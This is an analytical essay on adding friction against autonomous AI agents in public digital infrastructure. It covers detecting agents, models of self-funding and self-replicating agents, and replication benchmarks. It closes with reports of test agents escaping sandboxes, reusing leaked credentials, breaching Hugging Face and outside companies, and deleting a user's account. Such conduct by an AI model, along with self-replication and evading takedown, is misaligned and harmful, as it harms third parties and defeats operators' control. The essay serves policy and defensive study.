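# Deliberate friction against autonomous AI agents in public digital infrastructure

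## What does it mean to put friction in the way of AI agents?

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal through a series of its own actions, such as browsing, running code or buying a service. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, and from traditional programs, which cannot adapt to vague instructions. Agents do much of their work on public digital infrastructure, meaning the websites, code repositories, cloud computing and payment systems that are open to anyone online and that other services depend on, whoever owns them. Friction is a requirement deliberately added to an action so that it takes more time, money or computation, or requires disclosing information. The owners of such services have long used friction against spam and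 fraud. The newer question is whether they should use it against agents, especially those that nobody wants or supervises.

### From nothing to a live website

Putting a program online used to require a person at several points. Cloudflare (2026), a company that hosts websites and filters their traffic, described in April how an agent can now do nearly all of it. The user signs in to Stripe, a payments company, and tells the agent what to build. The agent picks the services it needs from a catalogue. Stripe vouches for the user, and Cloudflare opens an account and gives the agent a token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. The agent uses the token to start a paid subscription, buy a domain name and publish its code on Cloudflare's servers. After giving the instructions, the user only has to accept the terms of service and, if Stripe has no payment method on file,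 add one.

Cloudflare could slow the agent at every stage of this process. It could show the catalogue only to established customers. Before opening the account, it could ask for a passport or set a test that programs tend to fail. It could hold the token back for a day, or give newcomers one that permits very little. It could demand a deposit before the purchase, where Stripe already limits an agent's spending by default to $100 a month with any one provider. Finally, it could keep the finished site offline until a member of staff has looked at it.

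Seven weeks later the company removed several obstacles for agents, which can now publish code without any sign-up, browser login or ready-made token, according to Cloudflare's *Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments* (2026). Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* describes the lighter obstacles that replaced them. The agent's computer must first solve a puzzle, which in the documentation's example takes sixteen million small calculations, each starting from the result of the last. Cloudflare limits how often anyone may create these accounts and how much each can hold, and it may refuse requests that fail further abuse checks. After 60 minutes it deletes the account unless a person has signed in and claimed it. Consent to the terms is now minimal, since the command-line tool just prints a notice that continuing means accepting them.

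The reason for this is commercial. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque, in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, complain that an agent working in the background hits "a wall built for humans", gets stuck and may take its work to another provider. Willison (2026), a programmer who wrote a note with the same title, had a coding agent build a small web tool and published it using a temporary account. The feature worked, and Willison thought it just as interesting for people without an agent.

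Cloudflare built an agent-friendly interface, which is designed to let software agents use a service. Many such interfaces are open APIs (application programming interfaces), documented ways for one program to request data or actions from another. Others follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets AI models discover and call outside tools. A simpler form is llms.txt, a text file listing what a website contains and where AI systems can find it.

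### Operators, runaways and rogues

The operator of an agent is the person or company that runs it and can normally stop it. In the Cloudflare case, the operator is whoever typed the instruction. Things can go wrong without malice on either side. The April announcement mentions that a customer might fear the agent will go "a bit overboard" and buy dozens of domains. An agent that did so would be a runaway agent, which is one that keeps acting or spending beyond what anyone intended or is supervising, whether or not its goal is harmful.

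A rogue agent acts against the intentions of its developer and its operator. Suppose a software company tells its agent to speed up tests without using outside services, and the agent opens accounts elsewhere to get more computing power. The agent has gone rogue, even though it still runs on its developer's computers and an engineer can switch it off. *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) warns that talk of systems suddenly going "rogue" oversimplifies, because the risk comes mainly from people giving capable software permission to take consequential actions. The warning is fair, and the word is useful only when it describes behaviour that violates someone's instructions and makes no claim about what a machine wants.

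Whether an agent has an owner is a separate question. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires the resources for its own operation and needs no continuing human participation. An ordinary agent, by contrast, stops when its sponsor shuts down the process or withdraws the passwords. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no complete example existed when they wrote in April 2026, but they consider one a near-term possibility.

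Such an agent need not be rogue. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, describes an agent that trades for its owner from a digital wallet and keeps trading after the owner dies. At first the agent is still doing exactly what its owner asked, and it may not be breaking any law. Hu and Fangting expect its behaviour to drift later, because nobody is left to notice or correct it.

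These differences affect which kind of friction to choose. A spending cap restrains a runaway agent that buys domains, but wouldn't stop a rogue one that spends no money. An identity check might stop an agent that never had an owner, but an agent using the dead trader's credentials would still pass.

### What a website can tell about a visitor

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) sorts the information available to a web server about each request by where it comes from. The visitor's computer has to send its network address and the technical details of the encrypted connection. It can also send optional information, such as a line of text naming the browser and any login. The server adds what it can observe for itself, such as the time. None of this identifies what sent the request. The web does not authenticate visitors by default, and a script can send the same request as a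 browser.

A site's owner has to guess whether a visitor is a person or an agent. An IP address that sends ten times as many requests as its neighbours may belong to a program copying the site, or to a relay service with many customers. Visiting software reports its own browser name, which can be false. A login proves only that the visitor has valid credentials, and people now deliberately give theirs to agents.

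Agents that work through a browser are harder to tell apart from people. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) notes that many of them use a real browser, so they identify themselves to a website as a person's computer would. Some also run on the user's own machine, so their traffic comes from a home connection. To find out what still distinguishes them, Wang and colleagues built a test website and had seven agents book flights, shop and post in a forum, with a thousand trials for each agent. Fifty-six students did the same tasks. Typing, scrolling and mouse movement were a good guide, but browser details were not when several agents used the same browser. A classifier trained on the recordings detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one.

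Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with six agents in *Whose Agent Are You?* They logged connection details and request headers on the server, and clicks and pointer movements in the page. Using these data, a simple decision tree distinguished agents, people and older crawlers without a mistake. It needed time to do so, and after only three requests its F1 score, which combines missed detections with false ones, was a little over 60 percent.

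Both results are encouraging for site owners, but the tests used purpose-built sites and, as far as either paper reports, agents that had not been set up to avoid detection. Wang and colleagues expect that later agents may behave more like people. The method also depends on observing how a visitor uses a page, and an agent that calls an API produces no mouse movements to observe.

Even with perfect bot detection, the owner would still have to decide which visitors to allow. As Cloudflare puts it, "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." An assistant that buys one concert ticket for its user does the venue no more harm than if the user had bought it by hand. The owner wants to know the visitor's purpose and whether anyone is responsible for the visitor, but a request includes neither.

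### Friction as a form of regulation

The idea of governing online behaviour by deliberately adding obstacles owes much to the American scholars Frischmann and Benesch. In *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (2023), they argue that digital companies have pursued speed and ease so single-mindedly that people no longer get a chance to stop and think. Their model is the speed bump. A fallen branch also slows cars, but a town builds a speed bump deliberately, in a place it chooses, to make the road safer.

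Frischmann and Benesch distinguish friction-in-design, such as a company adding a delay to its own product, from friction-in-design regulation, where the state requires the delay or requires a result that only some such obstacle is likely to achieve. By this standard, Cloudflare's puzzle is friction-in-design, and a law requiring every hosting company to set one would be regulation. Much of their article defends such laws against the objection that they would violate the free speech guarantee in the US constitution. They compare these laws to rules against megaphones at night, which American courts review less strictly than bans on particular content because they restrict the manner of speech, not the content.

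They also list questions to ask about any obstacle: what kind of burden it creates, how it changes the behaviour of those who meet it, how the design produces it, what it is for, when it applies and who decides. The question of who decides is easy to forget. Residents can argue with their town about a speed bump, but a platform chooses its obstacles in private and seldom publishes the results.

Most of their examples concern people, which limits how far the theory applies to AI agents. In the interview *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, Frischmann explains that slowing things down gives people time to think for themselves and consider consequences. Twitter did this when it began asking users whether they wanted to open an article before sharing it, but an agent loses almost nothing by answering such a prompt. A cap like WhatsApp's limit on how widely users can forward a much-forwarded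 message, however, restricts a program as much as a person, at least for each account. WhatsApp reported a 70 percent fall in the spread of such messages after it introduced the limit.

Frischmann and Benesch credit the legal scholar Mark Lemley with a related distinction. Some friction slows people down so that they reflect, but leaves them free to go ahead. Other friction affects everyone to keep some people out, as a police checkpoint stops all drivers to find the drunk ones. Frischmann and Benesch acknowledge that a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, is closer to the checkpoint.

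Friction can also work against machines by using up their resources. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (2025) says a challenge should take the site almost no resources to issue and check, but take the agent far more to solve. The site should also be able to adjust the challenge so that well-behaved agents get through and only heavy use takes substantial resources. Friction can still prompt reflection if it makes the agent stop and fetch its operator, as when Stripe needs a payment method, because a person then has the chance to reconsider.

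### Seven things a service can demand

The measures differ most usefully in what they ask of a visitor, because that determines what the service learns when the visitor complies.

| Demand | Typical measure | What compliance shows |
|---|---|---|
| A test | CAPTCHA | The visitor solved a task meant to be hard for programs |
| Waiting | Rate limit: a cap on requests per client in a given time | Nothing about the visitor; the cap only restrains volume |
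| Computation | A puzzle that takes processor time | Some computer did the work |
| Money | Fee, deposit or charge per request | Someone was willing to pay |
| The operator's identity | Agent identity scheme: proof of which operator runs the agent, or which user it acts for | Someone has put a name to the agent |
| The customer's identity | Know-your-customer check: establishing a customer's legal identity before serving them | A known person or company holds the account |
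| Proof of a human | Proof of personhood: evidence that an account belongs to one real human, ideally without revealing which | One real human holds the account, though an agent may be using it |

The two identity rows cover different information. OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business sign requests from their platforms so that a website can verify the source, but the signature doesn't show which customer started the agent. A know-your-customer check identifies the customer behind an account, but doesn't show whether a person or a program is currently using it. Chan and colleagues compare linking an agent to a legal person with putting a licence plate on a car. They add that the link need not be public, since the service or a trusted third party could hold the name and release it only for legal action.

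Several measures depend on one another. A rate limit of ten requests per account does little to stop an operator who can open a thousand accounts. Creating many false users to get around a per-user limit is called a Sybil attack. This risk creates pressure to move from cheap, anonymous measures to ones that require users to identify themselves.

### Who bears the cost, and is it worth it?

Any of these measures is a good idea only if it burdens unwanted agents more than it burdens everyone else, and if that difference justifies the measure's drawbacks. Showing that a measure makes a site difficult for agents does not establish either condition. Conversely, *RADAR* (2026), which scores how easily agents can operate public-service websites, argues that a low score does not show that a government should remove the obstacle, because governments have to keep out harmful automation without blocking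 agents that citizens have properly authorised.

Bug bounty programs, in a neighbouring field, show how the first question can have a bad answer. Software companies pay outside researchers who report security flaws, usually through specialised platforms, and by 2025 those platforms were complaining that AI tools had flooded their queues with poor submissions. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) collects the platforms' responses, which resemble the entries in the table above. Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until one of their reports earns a payment. Cantina takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam. Other rules require researchers to provide a working demonstration of the flaw or to identify themselves. All of these rules burden honest researchers but don't affect criminals who exploit flaws, because those criminals never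 file reports.

Oyama and colleagues then model the consequences mathematically. In their main example, higher friction cuts the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reading reports costs the software company nothing, its total costs rise from 13.1 to 14.3 in the model's units, because attackers reach more of the flaws first. As the cost of reading reports rises, the loss shrinks, and beyond a threshold the company gains from the friction. At the values they tried, a company that keeps adjusting its rewards never gains.

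This is a model, not a measurement, and it assumes that attackers avoid the friction. Friction is better suited to a website's sign-up page, because an unwanted agent that needs an account there must meet the same requirement as everyone else, unless it can get one more easily from another provider.

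## What does an agent need to keep running without an owner?

An agent without an owner runs on somebody's computer, and whoever provides that computer usually expects payment. Qu and colleagues base their account of the self-sovereign agent on this dependence. Such an agent would have to earn money, spend it on computing and find a new host whenever an old one cut it off. Friction could interfere with any of these tasks, so their model is useful for working out how a fee or an identity check would affect an agent that nobody supervises.

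### Four properties and four levels

Qu and colleagues give the self-sovereign agent four properties. Operational independence means it runs programs and deals with online services without a person watching in real time. Resource autonomy means it can obtain and use enough money, computing credit or paid services to keep going without a fixed sponsor. Persistence means it can move to or restart on another host, so no single company can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means it can change its methods, tools or code when conditions change.

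An agent does not need to choose its own purpose to keep running without an owner. Qu and colleagues analyze only agents whose developer sets the goal, such as earning a steady income, and these agents change only how they pursue it.

They arrange the path to full independence in four levels, each with a different weak point.

| Level | What the agent can do | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and computing that a sponsor supplies | The sponsor ends the process or withdraws the credentials |
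| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money, buy services and cover its own costs | The host shuts down the server or closes the account |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Start copies on other hosts and pass on its keys, rules and memory | Hosts remove copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and install changes to its own code and tactics as well | Hosts would have to outpace it while it adapts to them |

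A Level 2 agent no longer needs an owner's money, but one company can still shut it down. If the agent runs on a single rented server, it stops when that server stops, even with a million dollars in its wallet. Level 2 is therefore the easiest level at which to intervene against an agent that funds itself.

Level 4 was the furthest from being achieved when Qu and colleagues wrote. An agent that works for weeks keeps building on its own earlier output, so a small mistake on the first day can spoil everything after it. When an agent changes its own code, an update that fixes one behaviour often breaks another. Without a human engineer to notice and undo the damage, a self-sovereign agent would need a reliable way to test each change and roll it back, which Qu and colleagues regard as an open problem.

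### The cost of staying online

The first condition in the model is that the agent breaks even. Over some period, such as a day or a week, its expected revenue must at least equal its operating cost:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}$$

The operating cost is the sum of five terms:

$$C_{\text{op}} = C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

$C_{\text{cloud}}$ covers server rental and storage, $C_{\text{inf}}$ covers inference (running the language model), $C_{\text{tx}}$ covers fees on cryptocurrency payments, $C_{\text{tool}}$ covers outside tools and paid APIs, and $C_{\text{retry}}$ covers money wasted on failed attempts. Requiring a deposit for a server would raise $C_{\text{cloud}}$, and a test that the agent often fails would raise $C_{\text{retry}}$. Friction can also reduce the income side of the inequality by keeping the agent out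 of places where it could earn.

A small added expense might be enough to stop an agent that has no owner to fund it. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company that Qu and colleagues cite, reports that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour in certain configurations. Suppose this dollar covers all the agent's costs, which is a generous assumption because popular agent software can be far more expensive to run. The agent then costs $24 a day, and if it earns $30 a day, it saves $6. Suppose a new check then wastes $10 a day in failed sign-ups. Costs rise to $34, the agent loses $4 a day, and a reserve of $100 runs out after 25 days.

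The check in this example stops the agent without identifying it, because the check costs more than the agent's profit. An agent with revenue of $60 a day would easily afford the same check, so whether a fee is large enough depends on the margins of the agents it is supposed to deter.

A company that prices an agent out of business may not get rid of it permanently, either. Hu and Fangting consider agents based on a blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of independent computers maintain. Such an agent freezes when its wallet is empty, but anyone can revive it by sending it money, even decades later. The revived agent would still have to find a working model and a host.

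### Copying faster than hosts can remove

The second condition concerns persistence. New copies must start at a higher rate than hosts take existing ones down:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

Qu and colleagues give no numbers for either rate, so the numbers here are also illustrative. Suppose each copy starts 0.5 new copies a day on average, and hosts remove 0.4 copies a day for each one running. The lineage grows by 10% a day and doubles in about a week. If a stricter sign-up process halves the number of successful sign-ups, each copy starts only 0.25 new ones a day. The lineage then shrinks by 15% a day and halves in under five days, even though the hosts are no better at finding copies than before.

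Averages leave out chance, which matters a great deal when there are few copies. In a standard birth-death model, a lineage that starts from one copy at the original rates, which produce growth on average, still has an 80 percent chance of dying out (0.4 divided by 0.5). If it starts from ten copies, the chance falls to about 11 percent. Obstacles should therefore help most early, while there are few copies. The calculation assumes that copies disappear independently. Real hosts could do better, because a company that recognises one copy can search for the rest and close all their accounts together.

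The two conditions also interact, because new copies cost money. If a new copy costs $12 to start, an agent that saves $6 a day can afford 0.5 copies a day. A one-off $10 charge for opening an account raises the cost to $22 and lowers the rate to 0.27 copies a day, below the 0.4 a day that hosts are removing. The lineage then shrinks, even though every copy still makes a profit.

Who keeps an agent's profit affects whether anyone remains responsible for it. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. Copies of the agent might share one wallet with the developer, who could stop them by withdrawing the funds. Each copy might instead have a private wallet and pay the developer a share of its surplus. In the third arrangement, each copy keeps everything it earns. Qu and colleagues expect the first two to appear earlier because developers gain from them. If they are right, many early cases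 will have a beneficiary whom investigators could trace through the payments, even if that person no longer gives the agent instructions.

### Renting a model or carrying one

Researchers use the word "replication" for two different things. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the application code, the software environment and the model weights, the billions of numbers a model learned in training. The agent that Qu and colleagues describe sends only its code, settings, keys and memory to a new server, and buys access to a language model through an API. This wouldn't count as self-replication under the stricter definition, because the model never leaves its provider's computers.

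An agent that rents its model needs only a small, cheap server, but every step it takes goes through the model provider, which can inspect its requests and close its account. If all copies of the agent use one account, closing it stops them all.

An agent that runs its own copy of a model doesn't depend on a model provider. It needs the model's weights and a more expensive computer with enough memory to run them. It would have to steal a closed model's weights from the developer, but it could download an open-weight model like anyone else, and nobody could take the weights back afterwards. Checks at model providers would therefore affect only agents that rent access to a model, while checks at cloud companies could affect both kinds.

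Neither would affect an agent that breaks into other people's machines, because its victims pay for the hardware and electricity. With almost no operating costs, the agent is barely constrained by the break-even condition, and its survival depends only on whether it copies itself faster than its copies are removed.

### What tests of replication have found

The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, published *RepliBench* in April 2025 as an early attempt to measure these abilities systematically. The Institute divided replication into four capabilities: obtaining model weights, obtaining money or computing, deploying a copy on a new machine, and keeping access to that machine. It wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and gave them to five leading models. The tests ran in a sealed environment with imitation versions of outside services such as cloud providers and payment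 processors.

The best model was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine at the hardest setting. Models could navigate a cloud company's website, rent a suitable machine and send a cryptocurrency payment. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They had trouble setting up copies that would last and extracting model weights protected by realistic security.

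The models also failed completely at the know-your-customer test, which required an agent to get a fabricated identity through a simple check. The Institute concluded that models would have great difficulty entering the ordinary financial system without human help. It expected this to change, because image generation had improved since it ran the tests.

*RepliBench* tests the parts of replication separately, so a model that can do each part might still fail to combine them. Failures are more informative, because a model that can't do a necessary part probably can't replicate. But a low score could reflect refusal as well as inability, since some models detected that they were in a simulation and refused to go on, and others skipped steps that looked unethical.

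The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. Success rates rose from less than 5 percent for the best model in early 2023 to more than 60 percent for two models by summer 2025. The strongest models were best at obtaining money and computing power and weakest at deploying copies and keeping them running. The Institute thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete the whole sequence undetected. It had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

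Those results are more than a year old, and experiments in 2026 went further in the stages where the earlier models were weak. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, researchers in May instructed models to replicate across deliberately vulnerable machines, and the models completed the whole process.

In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, looked at much cheaper hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They suggest that small models may be months away from being able to spread across household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. A model with nine billion parameters, small by current standards, got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its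 critics* (2026) summarises the other main experiments. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 copied itself to all eight machines in a closed test network in four trials out of five. Separately, the researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that nothing in these experiments counted as hacking, agency or self-replication, and that their design guaranteed success. His criticism has merit for the network test, because the imitation devices accepted connections without a login and were too small to run the model directing the copying, which ran on a separate server. Zhou and Freeman disclosed both facts and called the result an upper bound on real-world success.

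Their separate forecast assumes that small models keep improving at their historical rate, in which case one would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Kurtzer's objection doesn't refute the forecast, though the forecast also depends on how many real devices are as poorly protected as the imitation ones.

Speed is a more serious limitation. Those 15 boxes together produce 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 a day, which is not much for an agent that has to reason its way through an unfamiliar device. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to take days to double. If doubling took five days, for example, defenders would have to clean about one infected device in seven every day to keep the number from growing. A cloud company with good monitoring might manage that, but the owner of a smart oven is unlikely to know that anything is wrong.

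Friction at the point of sale would not hinder an agent that takes over devices, because it buys nothing. According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic advises making devices harder to take over and preparing for self-replicating models that never entirely go away.

### What agents earn

A few existing systems do part of what the model describes. Truth Terminal is a chatbot that manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and a BBC headline in 2025 called it a crypto millionaire. It reaches at most the second level of the four-level scale, since holding a wallet doesn't get a chatbot onto a new server.

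Spore.fun, which began in 2024, is a real but small example of agents that fund themselves and reproduce. Its agents have their own wallets and social media accounts, issue digital tokens to pay for their running costs, and produce successor agents. Hu and Fangting cite a study of Spore.fun which found that some agents survived and others went extinct under market pressure. The study also found that agents exploited quirks of the platform, and that their descendants came to behave differently from one another after exposure to social media.

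These cases are less impressive because of where the money comes from. Qu and colleagues note that most such systems have only one kind of income, typically from issuing meme coins, which are tokens that people buy mainly as a joke or in the hope of selling them for more. Novelty helps sell these tokens, and a chatbot with a wallet is no longer news once there are a thousand of them, so Truth Terminal's fortune is poor evidence of what an ordinary agent could earn. A platform could also cut off the income by changing its rules.

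There is little evidence on how well agents do ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark made from real freelance projects, found that a leading agent delivered acceptable work only 2.5 percent of the time, but models have improved so much since then that the figure is only of historical interest. A more suggestive case is an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is roughly $29 a day, slightly more than the $24 a day it would cost to run an agent at a dollar an hour. But the figures come from the builder's own LinkedIn post and cover only one week, and a person had set the agent up on a platform that paid for the posts.

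Qu and colleagues say researchers lack a good benchmark that measures revenue and cost together. Without one, it is hard to tell whether an agent made a profit on a job it completed. In April 2026 they found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long periods. They add that an agent need not be profitable at everything or all the time, and that occasional income from one narrow line of work might be enough.

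Better models should let agents do more kinds of work, but they don't guarantee a profit. If an ownerless agent can do a task for a dollar an hour, so can anyone else who runs the same model, and competition will push the price down towards a dollar an hour. The ownerless agent would have to match that price while also paying for failed sign-ups, replacement servers and lost accounts, and an ordinary business using the same model has few of those expenses. This is a reason to doubt that progress in AI alone will produce large numbers of agents that support themselves legally.

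### Can suppliers refuse computers and money?

To buy computing power, an agent needs a seller and a way to pay, and the seller or the payment company could demand to know who the customer is. In a typical know-your-customer check, the customer gives a name, date of birth and address, and the company compares them with an official document, a database or a live photograph. Banks and payment companies do this because laws against money laundering require it. They also have to watch for suspicious transactions after the account is open.

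Cloud companies have mostly been freer to decide how much identifying information to ask for. The sign-up task in *RepliBench*, which imitates Amazon's cloud service, includes confirming an email address and a phone number, neither of which establishes a legal identity. A payment card is often stronger evidence of identity, because a bank has usually identified its holder. A cloud company that requires a card relies on the bank's check, much as Cloudflare relies on Stripe to vouch for a user whose agent opens an account.

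A single identity check at sign-up is cheap, but it does little about an agent that has outlived its owner. Bank cards expire, and a bank will normally freeze an account when it learns that the customer has died. Cryptocurrency keys don't expire, and as Hu and Fangting observe, nothing on a blockchain shows whether a wallet's owner is dead or just inactive. Asking customers to confirm their identity every year would catch some abandoned agents that the sign-up check misses, but it would also give every other customer an annual chore.

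Governments could make such checks compulsory for cloud companies. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, mainly out of concern about foreign hackers using American servers. The proposal was not binding, and its scope is poorly suited to ownerless agents. If an agent ran on an account that an American once opened, the account would still be in an American's name, and the provider would have no reason to look further. A rule aimed at such agents would also have to cover domestic customers and require some evidence that the customer is still there.

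Agents can use cryptocurrency to avoid banks. Whoever has a wallet's secret key controls its money, so an agent can hold funds without a legal identity. Qu and colleagues list several services that accept cryptocurrency for access to language models and a growing number that accept it for servers. New payment protocols also let software pay without a person approving each purchase.

A company can accept cryptocurrency and still require a passport, but some sellers require neither a name nor an account. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, a speculative design for agents that carry out a dead person's wishes, Hu and Long (2026) cite an existing service, Venice.ai, which sells access to open-weight models for cryptocurrency without an account. They also describe networks that sell computing power to any buyer, including a program. Some of these networks use secure hardware that seals an agent's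 keys inside the processor, so even the person who deployed the agent cannot extract them.

People can still restrict an agent that nobody can delete. Many people prefer to be paid in stablecoins, tokens whose issuer promises to keep them worth a dollar, and the issuer can freeze them. Hu and Fangting list this as one way to quarantine such an agent, along with websites refusing to list it and data services refusing to supply it. Qu and colleagues similarly suggest that courts should be able to freeze or seize an agent's funds. An agent could avoid stablecoins, but it would then have to keep its savings in something whose value might fall by a fifth in a week, which is a risk for a business with a margin of $6 a day.

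### Would a lockdown hold?

People who think rented computing can be locked down argue that an agent's model runs on physical machines, whose owners can switch them off however the agent pays. Any capable agent also needs a lot of computing every hour it operates, so it can't buy once and then hide. If the large cloud companies and model providers all checked their customers, an ownerless agent would have to use small suppliers and would probably pay more for worse service.

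Qu and colleagues reply that an agent can spread itself across providers and countries, and that a cryptocurrency wallet reduces its dependence on any single institution. In their view, "centralized control affects prevalence, not existence". They likewise argue that liability discourages people who expect to be held responsible for what they release, but does little to stop someone who releases an agent anonymously as an experiment.

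Hu and Fangting describe an agent that is even harder to stop, one that runs on sealed hardware. They say responsibility for it is spread among the model provider, the chip manufacturer, the computing network and the holders of its tokens, none of whom can stop it. They cite The DAO, a rogue contract on Ethereum, a large blockchain. Stopping it in 2016 took a contested hard fork, a change to the network's rules that splits the chain.

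An AI agent is less like a contract on Ethereum than it seems. The contract is a small program that every computer in the network can run, but a capable language model is far too large for that and runs on particular machines. Sealed hardware keeps a machine's owner from reading the agent's keys, but the owner can still cut the power. Such an agent is hard to stop because it can move to other machines whose owners are willing to host it, and the supply of those machines could shrink.

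The claim that control affects the prevalence of agents but not their existence is also hard to reconcile with the model's second condition. If removals outpace new copies everywhere, the lineage dies out, so control has affected existence. The claim holds only while at least one supplier lets copies start faster than it removes them. That is plausible, since services without accounts already make money by asking customers no questions. But the outcome then depends on how much computing those suppliers have and what they charge for it, and a handful of agents on a small, expensive network is a different problem from a million on the largest clouds.

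Pressure on suppliers could give developers more reason to build agents that no platform can switch off. Qu and colleagues point out that account suspensions, API limits and policy changes are among the main hazards for agents that people run for profit today. An agent that can move between hosts is better protected against all of them, so developers gain more from building one as platforms become stricter.

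Even so, Qu and colleagues favour friction. They recommend watching for unusual patterns in the automated purchase of computing, adding costs to fully automated participation, and requiring a human in sensitive settings. This fits their view of prevalence, since a measure that leaves a few agents running can still be worthwhile if it prevents thousands. They also warn against dismissing the few, citing early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which looked marginal at first. Botnets also suggest a limit to customer checks, because the people who built them took over other people's computers and never had to open an account.

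## What have runaway agents done so far?

Nobody has documented an agent that supports itself for long, but in 2026 several AI developers and one government body found that agents in their cybersecurity tests had attacked outside organisations. In these tests, a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the model's full ability.

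The agents were both runaway and rogue, because no developer or tester wanted these attacks. But the agents had been told to attack something, and their instructions were often vague about where to stop.

### Borrowed accounts at Hugging Face

The largest incident began inside OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped the closed test environment on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained passwords and some internal data.

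Hugging Face stopped the agents on its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but did not name an operator. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test on 20 July, a week after the last break-in, and blocked the test the same day. It had missed an earlier chance on 27 June, when a security alert led its staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving each other messages on an internal server. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

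Sign-up checks mattered little in this case because the agents mostly used other people's accounts. They searched the internet for login credentials that users had published by accident, and found 14 for Hugging Face in a single public dataset. OpenAI (2026) counted four such accounts, each on a different service. The agents used one for storage and another for relaying traffic. They also used free web utilities, such as sites for sharing text or taking screenshots. OpenAI's report on the intrusion describes no CAPTCHA or identity check at any of these services.

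A stricter sign-up process would probably have changed little, since an agent using someone else's credentials doesn't need to sign up. Services that search for exposed credentials and cancel them quickly would have had a better chance of slowing the agents down. Even that might not have been enough, because the agents also exploited previously unknown security flaws.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

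OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in 141,006 test runs. Anthropic added a fourth in a longer assessment in September. In each case, its model, Claude, had to retrieve hidden data in a fictional scenario. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Irregular, an outside testing company, built all the test environments. The runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

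| Model | What it did to outside systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January 2026) | Gained administrator access to a third party's machine and read one person's details | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four similar runs) | Downloaded a real company's user data; in one run, deleted a user's account | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
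| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into systems unrelated to the test | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Anthropic doesn't mention anyone stepping in to stop any of these runs, and it didn't discover the January incident until August. Limits on time and computing ended two of the runs, so tighter limits might have ended them before they did harm.

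Some of the agents needed an easier way to quit their tasks. The Opus 4.6 agent tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept it going. Anthropic later replayed part of the research model's run and gave the model a command for quitting without penalty. In every replay that started from the point where its practice target went offline, the model quit within four turns.

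Anthropic mentions no sign-up test or identity check at the outside services in three of the four incidents. It says the agents in the first three incidents got in through basic weaknesses, so ordinary security would probably have helped more than a test for bots.

One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that a notice can help. The Opus 4.7 agent had found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and treated it as part of the exercise. In unmodified replays, the model acted against the company's site about 69 percent of the time. When Anthropic added a banner stating that the site did not permit access, the figure fell to 23 percent, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A banner costs almost nothing and could stop an agent that has misunderstood its task, though a criminal would ignore it.

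### The package that needed an email address

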